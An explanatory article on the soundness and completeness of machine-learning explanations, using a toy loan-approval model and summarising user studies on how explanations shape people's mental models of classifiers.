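# Soundness and completeness in explanations of machine-learning models, and why more information can leave people with wrong mental models

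## Machine-learning models, explanations and mental models

An explanation of a machine-learning model describes, in words, numbers or pictures, how the model arrives at its predictions. Developers attach explanations to models that are too complicated to read directly, such as those that score credit applicants or flag patients at risk of a disease. Researchers judge an explanation partly by its soundness (how true each part of it is of the model) and its completeness (how much of the model it describes). Neither measures what a person comes to believe about the model after reading the explanation, and people who receive only true statements about a model sometimes form wrong beliefs about it.

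### Models, features and predictions

A predictive model takes facts about a case, called features, and returns a prediction, which is an estimate of something not yet known. To train a model, developers run a learning algorithm over past cases with known outcomes, and the algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit those outcomes. The result may be a short list of rules. It may also be a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with so many adjustable numbers that reading them reveals little about why two cases received different predictions.

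A model small enough to check by counting makes the problems easier to see. Suppose a lender's model looks at three features, savings, income and debt, each of which is either high or low. It approves an applicant if savings are high, or if income is high and debt is low. One hundred people apply:

| Income and debt | High savings | Low savings |
|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 15, approved | 30, approved |
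| High income, high debt | 5, approved | 10, refused |
| Low income, low debt | 5, approved | 20, refused |
| Low income, high debt | 5, approved | 10, refused |

The model approves 60 of them: all 30 with high savings, and the 30 with low savings who combine high income with low debt.

### Kinds of explanation

The model refuses one of the ten applicants with low savings, high income and high debt, and she wants to know why. The lender could give her any of five things.

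A **feature attribution** gives each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from the average result (here a 60% approval rate) and divides the gap between that average and her refusal among the three features. It gives all hundred applicants her values, one feature at a time, records how much the approval rate changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over the six possible orders of the features. The attributions are about −0.49 for debt, −0.22 for savings and +0.11 for income, which add up to −0.60.

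A **counterfactual explanation** states a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction, such as "with low debt, you would have been approved" or "with high savings, you would have been approved."

An **ICE curve** (for individual conditional expectation) plots how the model's prediction for her changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Her curve for savings jumps from refusal to approval, while her curve for income stays flat at refusal, because her income makes no difference when her savings are low and her debt is high.

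A **surrogate model** is a simpler model that developers train to imitate the complex one and show in its place. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes how to build one. Developers train the complex model, collect its predictions on a set of cases, then train a readable model to reproduce those predictions. If the lender allows its surrogate only one feature, the closest imitation is "approve if income is high", which would have approved her.

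A **printed copy of the model** is the model itself, written out to be read, and here it is one sentence long. For a user study of medical risk models in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), Xuan, Small and colleagues printed one model as an equation with a table of its coefficients and drew the other as a tree of yes-or-no tests.

The attribution, the counterfactual and the ICE curve above are local explanations because each concerns one prediction. The surrogate and the printed copy are global because they concern the model's behaviour over all inputs. Some kinds of explanation come in both forms. An attribution can also rank features by importance to the model as a whole, and the textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* notes that averaging everyone's ICE lines produces a global chart, the partial dependence plot.

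These explanations also differ in which questions they can answer. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) determined this for three local explanations of a neural network that scored credit applicants on six features. They asked nine people without training in machine learning to answer four questions, using one explanation at a time.

| Question about one applicant | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
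|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact on the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the present value of a feature help or hurt? | Yes | No | No |
| Would the score rise or fall if a feature increased? | No | No | Yes |
| What could the applicant change to reach a given score? | No | Yes | Yes |

An explanation's scope is the set of questions it gives enough information to answer. Drawing a conclusion that the explanation does not support is an out-of-scope inference, and the refused applicant could easily make one. Her attribution gives debt more than twice the weight of savings, so she might wrongly conclude that raising her savings would not be enough to get her approved. It also gives her income a positive contribution, although no change in her income would alter the decision. The numbers correctly divide up the difference between her result and the average one, but they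 don't show what would happen if she changed something.

### Mental models

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict and explain what it does. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who believes that a computer displays whatever she types but remembers it only after she presses "save". Her picture leaves out nearly everything about computers, but it lets her correctly predict that she will lose her work if she switches the computer off without saving.

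She has a functional mental model, which means she knows how to use the system but has no detailed idea of how it works. A structural mental model includes how and why the system does what it does. An applicant with a functional model of the lender's system might know which documents to send and that paying off debt before applying has worked for friends. With a structural model, she would also know that high savings are enough on their own and that low debt helps only people who also have a high income. The difference matters in unfamiliar cases. For example, the friends' advice is useless to someone with low savings and a low income, but he couldn't tell that from a functional model. Kulesza and colleagues make a similar point, citing the design researcher Donald Norman, who reported many cases in which people acted on mistaken mental models and got results they did not expect.

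The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites work in which people with better mental models of an AI system performed better when working with it.

Trust and satisfaction are distinct from understanding, although studies of explanations often measure them together. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, list trust and mental models as separate measures. An explanation can raise a person's trust in a system without improving their understanding of it, and in some experiments even incorrect explanations raised trust. Satisfaction does not reliably rise with understanding either. Kulesza and colleagues tested a music recommender on 17 people and found that those with better mental models were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with its recommendations.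 The sample is too small to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that satisfied users understand the system.

### Four ways of testing a mental model

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, as *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) points out, so they have to infer it from what people do and say. They still disagree about how best to measure understanding. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) is fairly optimistic about inferring mental models, on the grounds that psychologists using different methods can arrive at the same picture of what someone believes. Studies of explanations use four main methods, which do not always give the same results.

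In **forward simulation**, a person predicts the model's output for a given input, sometimes with the help of an explanation. Counterfactual simulation is a related task that involves changing the input. In the version that *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes, the person changes a feature to get a different prediction. An advantage of both tasks is that the researcher can check the person's answers by running the model.

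However, a person can score well while holding a wrong belief about the model. Someone who thinks the lender's model approves everyone with a high income, and nobody else, will predict 80 of the 100 decisions correctly. They will be wrong about ten people with low income whose high savings got them approved, and ten with high income, high debt and low savings who were refused. A test that included few of these applicants would show almost no mistakes. The score should also be compared with a baseline, because a person who knows nothing about the model and answers "approved" every time already gets 60 right.

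The second method is to ask people to **state the rule**, in an interview or in writing. Kulesza and colleagues counted each participant's correct statements about the recommender, subtracted the incorrect ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Asking people to state the rule can expose the false belief about income immediately, but it can miss knowledge that they can't put into words.

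In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, according to whether one short stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley. A coloured overlay, in the style of a feature attribution, highlighted part of each curve. The overlay marked the deciding stretch exactly for one group of 51 people and was shifted by varying amounts for the others. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback, and then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

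In the group with the correct overlay, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly, but only 12 of them could state the rule. Nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Of the 14 people who stated the rule correctly, 12 also predicted well. A correct statement therefore looked like good evidence of understanding, but a wrong one was weaker evidence of a lack of understanding, because some of those nine may have learned to link the shape under the overlay with a class and then struggled to describe it. Correct statements were less reliable evidence when the overlay covered only 85% of the right stretch. In that group, 17 people stated the rule correctly but only 8 of them predicted well, perhaps because a person can know what to look for and still look in the wrong place. These results support the advice of Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), who recommended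 combining prediction tasks with interviews afterwards in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA.

**Self-rating** is the easiest method. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement such as "I understand how the AI works". In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 59% of the group with the correct overlay agreed, as did 40% and 37% of the two groups with the most badly placed overlays. Those two groups correctly predicted only about 54% and 53% of the AI's decisions, when guessing would have given 50%. Ratings rose with accuracy only among people who saw the correct overlay, and the correlations were modest, between 0.28 and 0.43. Self-ratings are useful for finding out how an explanation feels to its readers, but they fail to measure understanding among people who have misunderstood, which is where a designer most needs them.

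The fourth method uses **questions whose right answer may be "cannot tell from this explanation"**. In 2023, Xuan and colleagues showed 200 people several kinds of explanation and asked them to judge statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One explanation ranked the features of a diabetes model by overall importance. Participants then considered whether raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the model's predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because a ranking doesn't show whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the prediction. In the lender's case, the refused applicant who has seen only her attribution should give the same answer to "would low debt have got me approved?", even though the model would have approved her with low debt.

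Such questions can reveal errors that the other methods miss. In the online part of the 2026 study of credit scores by Xuan and colleagues, participants who saw a feature attribution with no further help answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly, but recognised only 28.7% of the questions that the attribution could not answer. A researcher who had asked only the answerable questions would have reported that most readers understood. The method is still limited, because it tests whether people understand the explanation. Someone could answer "cannot tell" whenever that is correct and still know very little about the model.

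### The case for adding true information

If an explanation leaves people with a wrong mental model, the obvious remedy is to tell them more. Kulesza and colleagues hypothesized in 2013 that more information in an explanation would help users build better mental models. The argument for this depends on five premises.

1. The added information is true of the model.
2. It covers something that was missing.
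3. The reader takes it in.
4. The reader concludes only what it supports.
5. The reader gives up beliefs that conflict with it.

If all five hold, the reader's mental model must improve. She gains a true belief, and any belief she gives up was false, because it conflicted with a truth.

The person in the earlier example thinks that the lender approves everyone with a high income and nobody else, so he predicts 80 of 100 decisions correctly. The lender then tells him, truthfully, that high savings are enough for approval. If he draws only the conclusion this supports and drops his belief that a low income always means refusal, he will expect approval for anyone with high savings or a high income, and will predict 90 decisions correctly. He will still be wrong about the ten people with high income, high debt and low savings, whom the new statement doesn't cover.

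If the lender had instead told him that it refuses people with low savings and low income, he would have learned nothing, since he already expected those refusals. He could just as easily skip the sentence about savings, or treat it as a rare exception to a rule about income, and stay at 80 either way. Kulesza and colleagues cite evidence that people do this. Tullio and co-workers studied software that predicted whether office workers were available, and found that its users often tried to fit contradictory evidence into the mental model they already had.

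Or he might take the sentence to mean that applicants with low savings are always refused. He would then predict refusal for the 30 applicants who qualify through high income and low debt, and his score would fall to 70. He would understand the model less well than before, even though the sentence was true, relevant and new to him, and he paid attention to it. A developer can check whether an added sentence is true by comparing it with the model, but needs experiments with readers to find out how they will interpret it.

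## Soundness, or whether an explanation is true of the model

Kulesza and colleagues defined soundness in 2013 as the extent to which each component of an explanation is truthful in describing the underlying system, or "nothing but the truth" for short. A developer tests it by comparing the explanation with the model. They borrowed the word from formal logic, where a set of rules for deriving statements is sound if every statement it can produce is true. One false result makes a logical system unsound, but explanations can be more or less sound. An explanation with nine true statements about a model and one false one is still mostly sound.

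Developers often deliberately make an explanation less sound by describing a system as simpler than it is. In Kulesza and colleagues' music recommender, 100 decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no tests) voted on whether a listener would like a song. To make a less sound explanation, the researchers showed people a single tree trained to reproduce the outcomes of those votes. They made an even less sound one by training a tree with only one test. Both trees are surrogates like the one the lender might show its applicants.

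Most researchers now call this property faithfulness, fidelity or correctness. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, treat the three words as synonyms for how accurately an explanation reflects a model's predictions. Baer and colleagues treat them as synonyms for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can get the predictions right and the reasoning wrong, so it can be faithful by the first definition but not the second. Kulesza and colleagues use "fidelity" to cover both soundness and completeness.

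### Truth about the model and truth about the world

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) used an image classifier that had learned to tell huskies from wolves from the background. Suppose it labels an animal a wolf because there is snow behind it. An explanation that cites the snow is true of the model, even though snow is a very poor guide to recognising wolves. An explanation that cites the muzzle would describe a better way to recognise them, but it would be false of the model. A developer deciding whether to release the classifier needs the explanation about snow, because the one about the muzzle would hide the fault.

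The same distinction applies to the lender. "High debt is the reason you were refused, given your savings" describes the model, and anyone can check it by changing the debt and running the model again. Checking a claim about borrowers, such as "People with high debt don't repay their loans", requires repayment records. An explanation can be sound even if the lender's model is badly wrong about who repays, as long as it describes the model accurately.

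Plausibility differs from soundness because it depends on the reader. Colin and colleagues warn that a person may agree with the evidence in an explanation even though the model doesn't use that evidence. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues proposed calling explanations with low faithfulness and high plausibility "bogus explanations". They tested some on people judging whether a Eurovision song was a winner or a loser. Participants leaned towards their own intuitive choices, and fewer of those who received bogus explanations followed the AI. Plausible explanations therefore don't always persuade people, and a reader who finds one convincing still doesn't know whether it is sound.

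### Three ways to measure soundness

For a surrogate, the usual measure is how often it agrees with the model. Developers run both on the same cases and count the matches. If *f* is the model, *g* is the surrogate and x₁ to xₙ are the cases, then:

agreement = (number of cases where g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) ÷ n

The lender's one-feature surrogate, "approved if income is high, otherwise rejected", is the same rule as the false belief about income in the earlier example. As in that example, it correctly predicts 80 of the model's 100 decisions (50 approvals and 30 rejections). Its agreement with the model is therefore 80%, compared with 60% for a surrogate that approves everyone.

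The score also depends on which cases the developer chooses. If the lender tests each of the eight combinations of high and low savings, income and debt once, the income rule agrees with the model on only five, while the rule "approved if savings are high" agrees on seven. But the savings rule matches the model on just 70 of the 100 real applicants, so the income rule is the better surrogate for the people who actually applied. An average can also hide a group for which a rule is always wrong, as the income rule is for the ten applicants with low savings, high income and high debt.

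A feature attribution makes no predictions of its own, so researchers can't test it by comparing predictions with the model's outputs. Instead, they remove features from an input one at a time, starting with the largest attribution, and record how the model's score changes after each removal. If the attribution ranked the features correctly, the score should change sharply at the start. Colin and colleagues used a version of this test called deletion, which removes pixels from an image and counts a faster drop in the classifier's score as a better result.

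A model usually can't run with a feature missing, so the researcher has to put something in its place. The refused applicant has low savings, high income and high debt. The lender could "remove" her savings by substituting the most common value among the hundred applicants. That value is low, like hers, so the decision doesn't change and her savings appear irrelevant. Or the lender could substitute the savings of applicants picked at random. Thirty of the hundred have high savings, so the model would approve her 30% of the time. The two tests give different results about whether her savings had any influence, although the model and the applicant are the same in both.

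With images, the substitute might be a grey patch or a blur. As Colin and colleagues point out, this favours attribution methods that use the same substitute in their own calculations. An image full of grey patches is also unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the classifier's score may drop for that reason alone. One remedy is to retrain the classifier after each removal, but then the researcher is testing a series of new classifiers rather than the original.

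In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined measures of this kind for saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. They found that researchers calculated the measures inconsistently and that the differences could significantly change the result. The scores could also be statistically unreliable from one heatmap to the next. A ranking of explanation methods by such scores may therefore reflect the details of the test as much as the soundness of the methods.

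The remaining approach is to create data for which the right explanation is known in advance. A researcher places the deciding feature in a particular part of each image or curve, trains a model on the results, and measures how much of the explanation's highlighted area falls within that part. This avoids removing anything, but it only works if the model learned to use the intended feature, which high accuracy doesn't guarantee. If the model relies on a shortcut instead, a heatmap that correctly highlights the shortcut will get a poor score.

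The problem is worse with ordinary photographs, where researchers often compare the heatmap with boxes that people have drawn around the objects. In the husky example, a sound heatmap would highlight the snow and score badly against a box around the animal. Kares and colleagues cite the criticism that such measures cannot distinguish a mistake in the heatmap from a mistake in the model. Overlap is a good measure of soundness only when the researcher already knows what the model uses.

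### Right outputs for the wrong reasons

Suppose all 60 approved applicants happened to apply at a branch, and all 40 refused applicants applied online. A surrogate with the single rule "approved if the application came from a branch" would match the model's decisions in all 100 cases. But the model uses only savings, income and debt. If the refused applicant read this explanation and applied again at a branch, the lender would refuse her again.

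The surrogate is unsound despite its perfect agreement. Everyone approved in the hundred applications had applied at a branch, but the model doesn't approve people because they apply at a branch. A lender that gives applicants the rule as the explanation for its decisions is therefore telling them something false. This can easily happen when features tend to occur together, because the past cases don't show which of them the model used.

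A stricter test would require agreement on every possible input, including combinations that no applicant has submitted. The branch rule would fail this test if someone changed only where an application came from. A surrogate could pass it and still work quite differently from the model. Suppose the lender replaced its model with a neural network that made the same decisions as the old model for all eight combinations of savings, income and debt. The rule "Approved if savings are high, or if income is high and debt is low" would be entirely true of who gets approved and what would change a decision, but false of the arithmetic inside the network.

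An applicant has no reason to care about the network's arithmetic, but an engineer who wants to modify it does. Kulesza and colleagues took a view close to the engineer's when they treated a single tree as less sound than the 100 trees it imitated, because the recommender didn't choose songs with a single tree. Whether a surrogate is sound therefore depends on what its developers say it describes. An agreement score is good evidence about the model's outputs on similar cases, but much weaker evidence about how the model produces them.

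### Does a sounder explanation improve understanding?

Baer and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment to vary soundness while keeping everything else about the explanation the same. In the experiment, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify wavy curves. Each curve had 200 points, and the AI's decision depended on whether a stretch of 30 points contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve had bumps of similar size, so people needed the coloured overlay to find the one the AI used.

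The researchers moved the overlay sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the deciding stretch. They gave each participant one level and kept the colours, smoothness and noise the same for everyone. The overlay showed where to look but gave no clue about which class the AI would choose. This precaution was important because people can use some explanations to predict a model's output without understanding the model. Colin and colleagues give the example of an attribution that merely encodes the model's prediction, which would let someone predict perfectly while learning nothing about how the model works.

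| Overlap with the deciding stretch | People | Average share of decisions predicted correctly | Standard deviation (percentage points) | People who stated the right rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues decided to count a loss of at least ten percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20 predictions, as meaningful. Accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% overlap than with the exact overlay, and 16.5 points lower at 55%. The fall of 8.1 points between 85% and 70% was also statistically significant. Between 70% and 55%, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a loss of ten points or more.

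The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so a slightly misplaced overlay might have done considerable harm or none. This uncertainty is inconvenient because real explanation methods could plausibly differ by this much.

Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which losing more soundness makes no further difference. Accuracy may instead have declined steadily until it was close to guessing. People at 70% were only 4.4 points above guessing, so accuracy would level off below that in either case. The speed of the decline is more surprising, because at 70% the overlay still covered 21 of the 30 deciding points, yet it was of little use to most people.

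With the exact overlay, some participants predicted very well and others did little better than guessing. Twenty-three of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 decisions right, whereas nobody in the 70% or 55% groups got more than 15. So the less sound explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out what the AI was doing. Those who succeeded with the exact overlay tended to do so early. The exact-overlay group's average was reliably above chance by the seventh practice curve, while none of the other three groups reached that level during practice.

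However, 28 of the 51 people who saw a completely accurate overlay failed to reach 16 correct predictions. Baer and colleagues could not determine why. The overlay showed people where to look, but they still had to discover that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. Some may never have understood what the colours were for. When asked for the AI's rule, 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighted areas and didn't mention the curve. Of the people who predicted well with the completely accurate overlay, only about half could say what the AI was looking for.

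Self-ratings rose with accuracy only in the group with the exact overlay, and there mainly among people who predicted well. The correlations between accuracy and the five ratings ranged from 0.21 to 0.33 for the 23 strong predictors and from −0.15 to 0.10 for the other 28. These groups are small, and dividing people by their accuracy makes the correlations hard to interpret. In the 85% group, most of the correlations were near zero across the whole group, although some people in it predicted well.

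### What a simulated classifier can and cannot show

Baer and colleagues ran this experiment without a trained model. They generated the curves, decided the classes themselves and presented them as an AI's decisions. This let them set the soundness of each explanation exactly and be sure that a correct overlay marked the true reason for each decision. With a real model, they would have had to estimate soundness using the imperfect measures above.

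But the results are difficult to apply to real explanations. Moving an overlay sideways produces one kind of error, while a real attribution method might scatter its highlights or consistently highlight the wrong kind of feature. There is also no way to convert 70% overlap into a score on a removal test, so a developer can't use a method's published score to tell whether it is above the threshold. Real models also tend to use more complicated rules than "peak or valley", which most participants already found hard.

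The simulated AI was also always right, so an overlay that was true of the AI was true of the task as well. The experiment therefore can't show how people would respond to a sound explanation of a faulty model, such as the husky classifier. It also had no group without an overlay, so it's unclear whether the badly placed overlays misled people or just didn't help them.

### Earlier experiments with incorrect explanations

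Earlier experiments compared correct explanations with incorrect ones, without testing the levels in between. Most also used "incorrect" to mean something other than unsound.

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 136 people identified birds in photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. The AI identified half of the birds correctly. Some participants saw explanations in words, and others saw the three most similar photographs. An explanation counted as incorrect if the words didn't fit the species that the AI had named, or if at least two of the three photographs showed other species. Among non-experts who saw written explanations, accuracy was 48.8% when the explanation was correct and 42.9% when it was incorrect. Among those who saw photographs, the figures were 49.3% and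 36.7%.

When experts had identified a bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs didn't match the AI's species, but only 29% of the time if the photographs matched. Three matching photographs apparently made the wrong answer more convincing. In some cases, the mismatched photographs may have been the sounder explanation. Morrison and colleagues selected the photographs by comparing computer-extracted image features, so a mixed set could accurately show that the system had trouble distinguishing several species.

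*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment from August 2024 in which 160 people classified buildings by architectural style. Three quarters of them had help from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and the researchers used only buildings that it had classified correctly. People who also received correct explanations classified 92.5% of the buildings correctly, compared with 86.0% for those who received incorrect ones. The researchers then took the AI away and tested everyone on new buildings. People who had seen correct explanations scored 72.5% and those who had seen incorrect ones scored 63.3%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Both groups did better than people who had never had help, who scored 51.3%. The evidence that incorrect explanations made people less accurate while they were using the AI is therefore stronger than the evidence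 that they made people learn less from it.

Spitzer and colleagues checked whether an explanation fitted the AI's answer, was right about architecture, and mentioned features visible in the picture. Their incorrect explanations failed the first two checks and passed the last. An explanation could pass all three checks and still be unsound, because none of them compares it with how the model reached its answer. The researchers acknowledge that a language model's explanation may not reflect its reasoning, so even their "correct" explanations may have been unsound.

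Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) also paired accurate advice with misleading explanations, using logic puzzles, and found that the explanations influenced people's decisions. As Baer and colleagues point out, all three studies measured how well people did a task with an AI's help. People who see a strange explanation may trust the AI less and ignore good advice, which lowers their score without showing anything about their mental model. These experiments show that wrong explanations can damage decisions, but they are poor evidence about whether soundness improves understanding.

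### Do the most faithful methods help people most?

Colin and colleagues compared six existing attribution methods, in experiments with 1,150 people, to see whether those with the best soundness scores were also the most useful. Participants studied images and a classifier's predictions, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted the classifier's output for new images without heatmaps. The researchers measured each method's usefulness by dividing the accuracy of people who had studied its heatmaps by the accuracy of people who had studied none.

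On the husky and wolf images, people who had studied heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's outputs after three rounds of training, compared with 62.9% for people who had studied no heatmaps. Several methods also helped people predict how a classifier would sort leaves from two families, but none helped with a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

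Soundness, as measured by deletion, did not explain these differences. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful, and the overall relationship was weak and possibly negative. In 2025, Kares and colleagues found a similar mismatch with 166 participants and three heatmap methods. Guided Backpropagation, which tends to highlight edges, had the best mathematical scores, while Grad-CAM, which colours broader regions, did most to improve people's ability to judge the classifier.

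The comparisons of existing methods suggest that a developer can't use a soundness score as a substitute for testing an explanation on people. They don't show that soundness is unhelpful, because the methods' heatmaps also differ in appearance and complexity, and people may have found some easier to read. The deletion scores may also be poor measures of soundness, for the reasons given above. Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by keeping the appearance of the overlay constant and setting its accuracy themselves, and they found that large losses of soundness reduced understanding.

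Colin and colleagues suspected that the heatmaps failed on the foxes because they showed which parts of the image the classifier used, but not which features it detected there. They found that methods were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. A heatmap that highlights an animal's ears, for instance, doesn't show whether the classifier is responding to pointed ears, narrow ears or something else. The heatmap could be perfectly sound and still lack this information.

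## Completeness, or how much of the model an explanation describes

Kulesza and colleagues defined completeness as the extent to which an explanation describes all of the underlying system, or "the whole truth". The term, like "soundness", comes from formal logic, where a set of rules is complete if it can produce every true statement. A sound explanation can still leave out almost everything. "The model looks at your debt" is true of the lender's model, but the refused applicant could do very little with it.

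"All of the system" could mean every input the model might receive, every part of the process behind a prediction, or everything a reader needs to answer a particular question. An explanation can be complete in one of these senses and badly incomplete in another.

### Covering every input

"The model approves everyone with high savings" is never wrong about the lender's model, but it applies to only 30 of the 100 applicants. Its coverage is therefore 30%:

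coverage = (number of cases the explanation applies to) ÷ n

The one-feature surrogate approves people with high income and refuses everyone else. It covers all 100 applicants but gets 20 of them wrong. The savings rule makes no mistakes but doesn't cover 70 of the applicants.

The lender can raise the coverage by adding more true statements:

| Statement | Applicants it adds | Total covered |
|---|---:|---:|
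| The model approves everyone with high savings | 30 | 30 |
| It approves everyone with high income and low debt | 30 | 60 |
| It refuses everyone with low savings and low income | 30 | 90 |
| It refuses everyone with low savings and high debt | 10 | 100 |

The second statement applies to 45 people, but the first already covers 15 of them because they have high savings. Together, the two statements cover every approval. The lender could then replace the last two statements with "and it refuses everyone else", which covers the remaining 40 people in five words. Without those words, a reader can't tell whether the list of ways to get approved is complete.

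Like agreement, coverage depends on which cases the developer counts. High savings appear in four of the eight possible combinations of features, so the savings rule covers half of the combinations, but it covers less than a third of the actual applicants.

### Covering every part of the process

Kulesza and colleagues varied completeness mainly by changing which kinds of information people received. They took the kinds from a list by the researchers Lim and Dey, and used four of them:

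- **Inputs** are the features that the system can use. The music recommender's were song details such as tempo and loudness, and the lender's are savings, income and debt.
- **Model** information is an overview of how the system makes decisions. For the recommender, this was a flow chart that began with a listener's favourite musicians and ended with a list of songs.
- **Why** information gives the reasons for one decision, such as the refused applicant's high debt and low savings.
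- **Certainty** is how confident the system is in a decision. The recommender might be 93% confident that someone would like a song. The lender's model has no certainty to report, because it only approves or refuses.

An explanation can include most of these and still cover few inputs. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that its model considers savings, income and debt, that it learned from past loans, and that her high debt counted against her. She still couldn't predict the decision for anyone else. The full approval rule gives the decision for every possible applicant, but it leaves out the past loans from which the lender's learning algorithm derived it.

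These kinds of information also have no common unit. Kulesza and colleagues made some explanations more complete by adding a certainty score and by showing more of the 15 similar listeners whose tastes the recommender had used to choose artists. An explanation with both additions is clearly more complete than one with neither, but there is no obvious way to decide whether a certainty score adds more completeness than five extra listeners.

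### Covering what a question needs

The refused applicant wants to know what would get her approved. "The model approves everyone with high savings" doesn't cover her present case, because her savings are low, but she learns from it that high savings would have got her approved. If the lender adds that the model would also have approved her with low debt, she knows the only two single changes that would have worked, so the explanation is complete for her question. Her brother, who has low savings and a low income, still can't tell from it whether the model would approve him.

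In this sense, an explanation is complete for every question within its scope.

A developer can't answer every possible question about a model. Korman and Khemlani (2018), in *How people detect incomplete explanations*, cite the philosopher Carl Hempel, who thought the idea of a complete explanation was "self-defeating" because anything we might explain has infinitely many aspects. The lender can list the model's decisions for all eight combinations of features, but someone can still ask why the model considers debt or why past borrowers with high debt didn't repay. But if the developer chooses a specific question, an explanation can answer it completely, and the developer can check whether it does.

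### Attributions that add up

Researchers who work on feature attributions use "completeness" for something else. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method called integrated gradients, which compares the input with a baseline, a reference input chosen to represent the absence of information. For an image classifier, the baseline might be a completely black image. Their completeness axiom requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the two predictions. If F is the model, x is the input, x′ is the baseline and aᵢ is the attribution of feature i, then:

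a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Integrated gradients meets this requirement by moving from the baseline to the input in a straight line. At each point on the line, the method measures how steeply the prediction changes with each feature. A feature's attribution is its average slope along the line, multiplied by the distance the feature has moved:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average slope of F with respect to xᵢ along the line)

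Each small change in the prediction is the sum of the parts due to the individual features, so all the parts together add up to the total change. Other methods have the same property under different names. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists "efficiency", "local accuracy" and "summation-to-delta". The refused applicant's SHAP values also have this property, since they add up to the gap between her result and the average approval rate.

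Sundararajan and colleagues described the axiom as a sanity check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". If a model sets someone's insurance premium, for example, the attributions shouldn't leave part of the premium unexplained. But attributions can account for all of one prediction and still leave out most of what the model does.

Two very small models show why. One multiplies its two inputs, and the other averages them:

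| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ · x₂ | (x₁ + x₂) ÷ 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the averaging model's slope for each feature is always 0.5, so each feature gets an attribution of 0.5. In the multiplying model, the slope for x₁ equals the current value of x₂, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the line, so it averages 0.5. The slope for x₂ also averages 0.5. Both models therefore have attributions of 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1, as the axiom requires. But setting x₁ to 0 reduces the output to 0 in the multiplying model and to 0.5 in the averaging model, and someone who has seen only the attributions can't tell which will happen.

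Sarpong and Commey use the multiplying model to show how much the baseline matters. If the baseline is (1, 0), the attributions become 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, because only x₂ differs between the baseline and the input. The averaging model would get 0 and 0.5, so this second baseline happens to distinguish the two models. But a reader might now take the 0 to mean that x₁ doesn't matter, although setting x₁ to 0 would reduce the multiplying model's output from 1 to 0.

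The attributions can also change when the model's behaviour doesn't. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when a dataset contains the same feature twice, using a version of SHAP that accounts for which features occur together. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. By the paper's formulas, the multiplying model's attributions at (1, 1) are again 0.5 and 0.5. If the dataset has an extra column that always matches x₂, and SHAP treats it as a third feature, x₁ gets about 0.67 while x₂ and its copy get about 0.17 each. The total is still 1 and the model makes the same predictions, but x₁ now appears four times as important as x₂.

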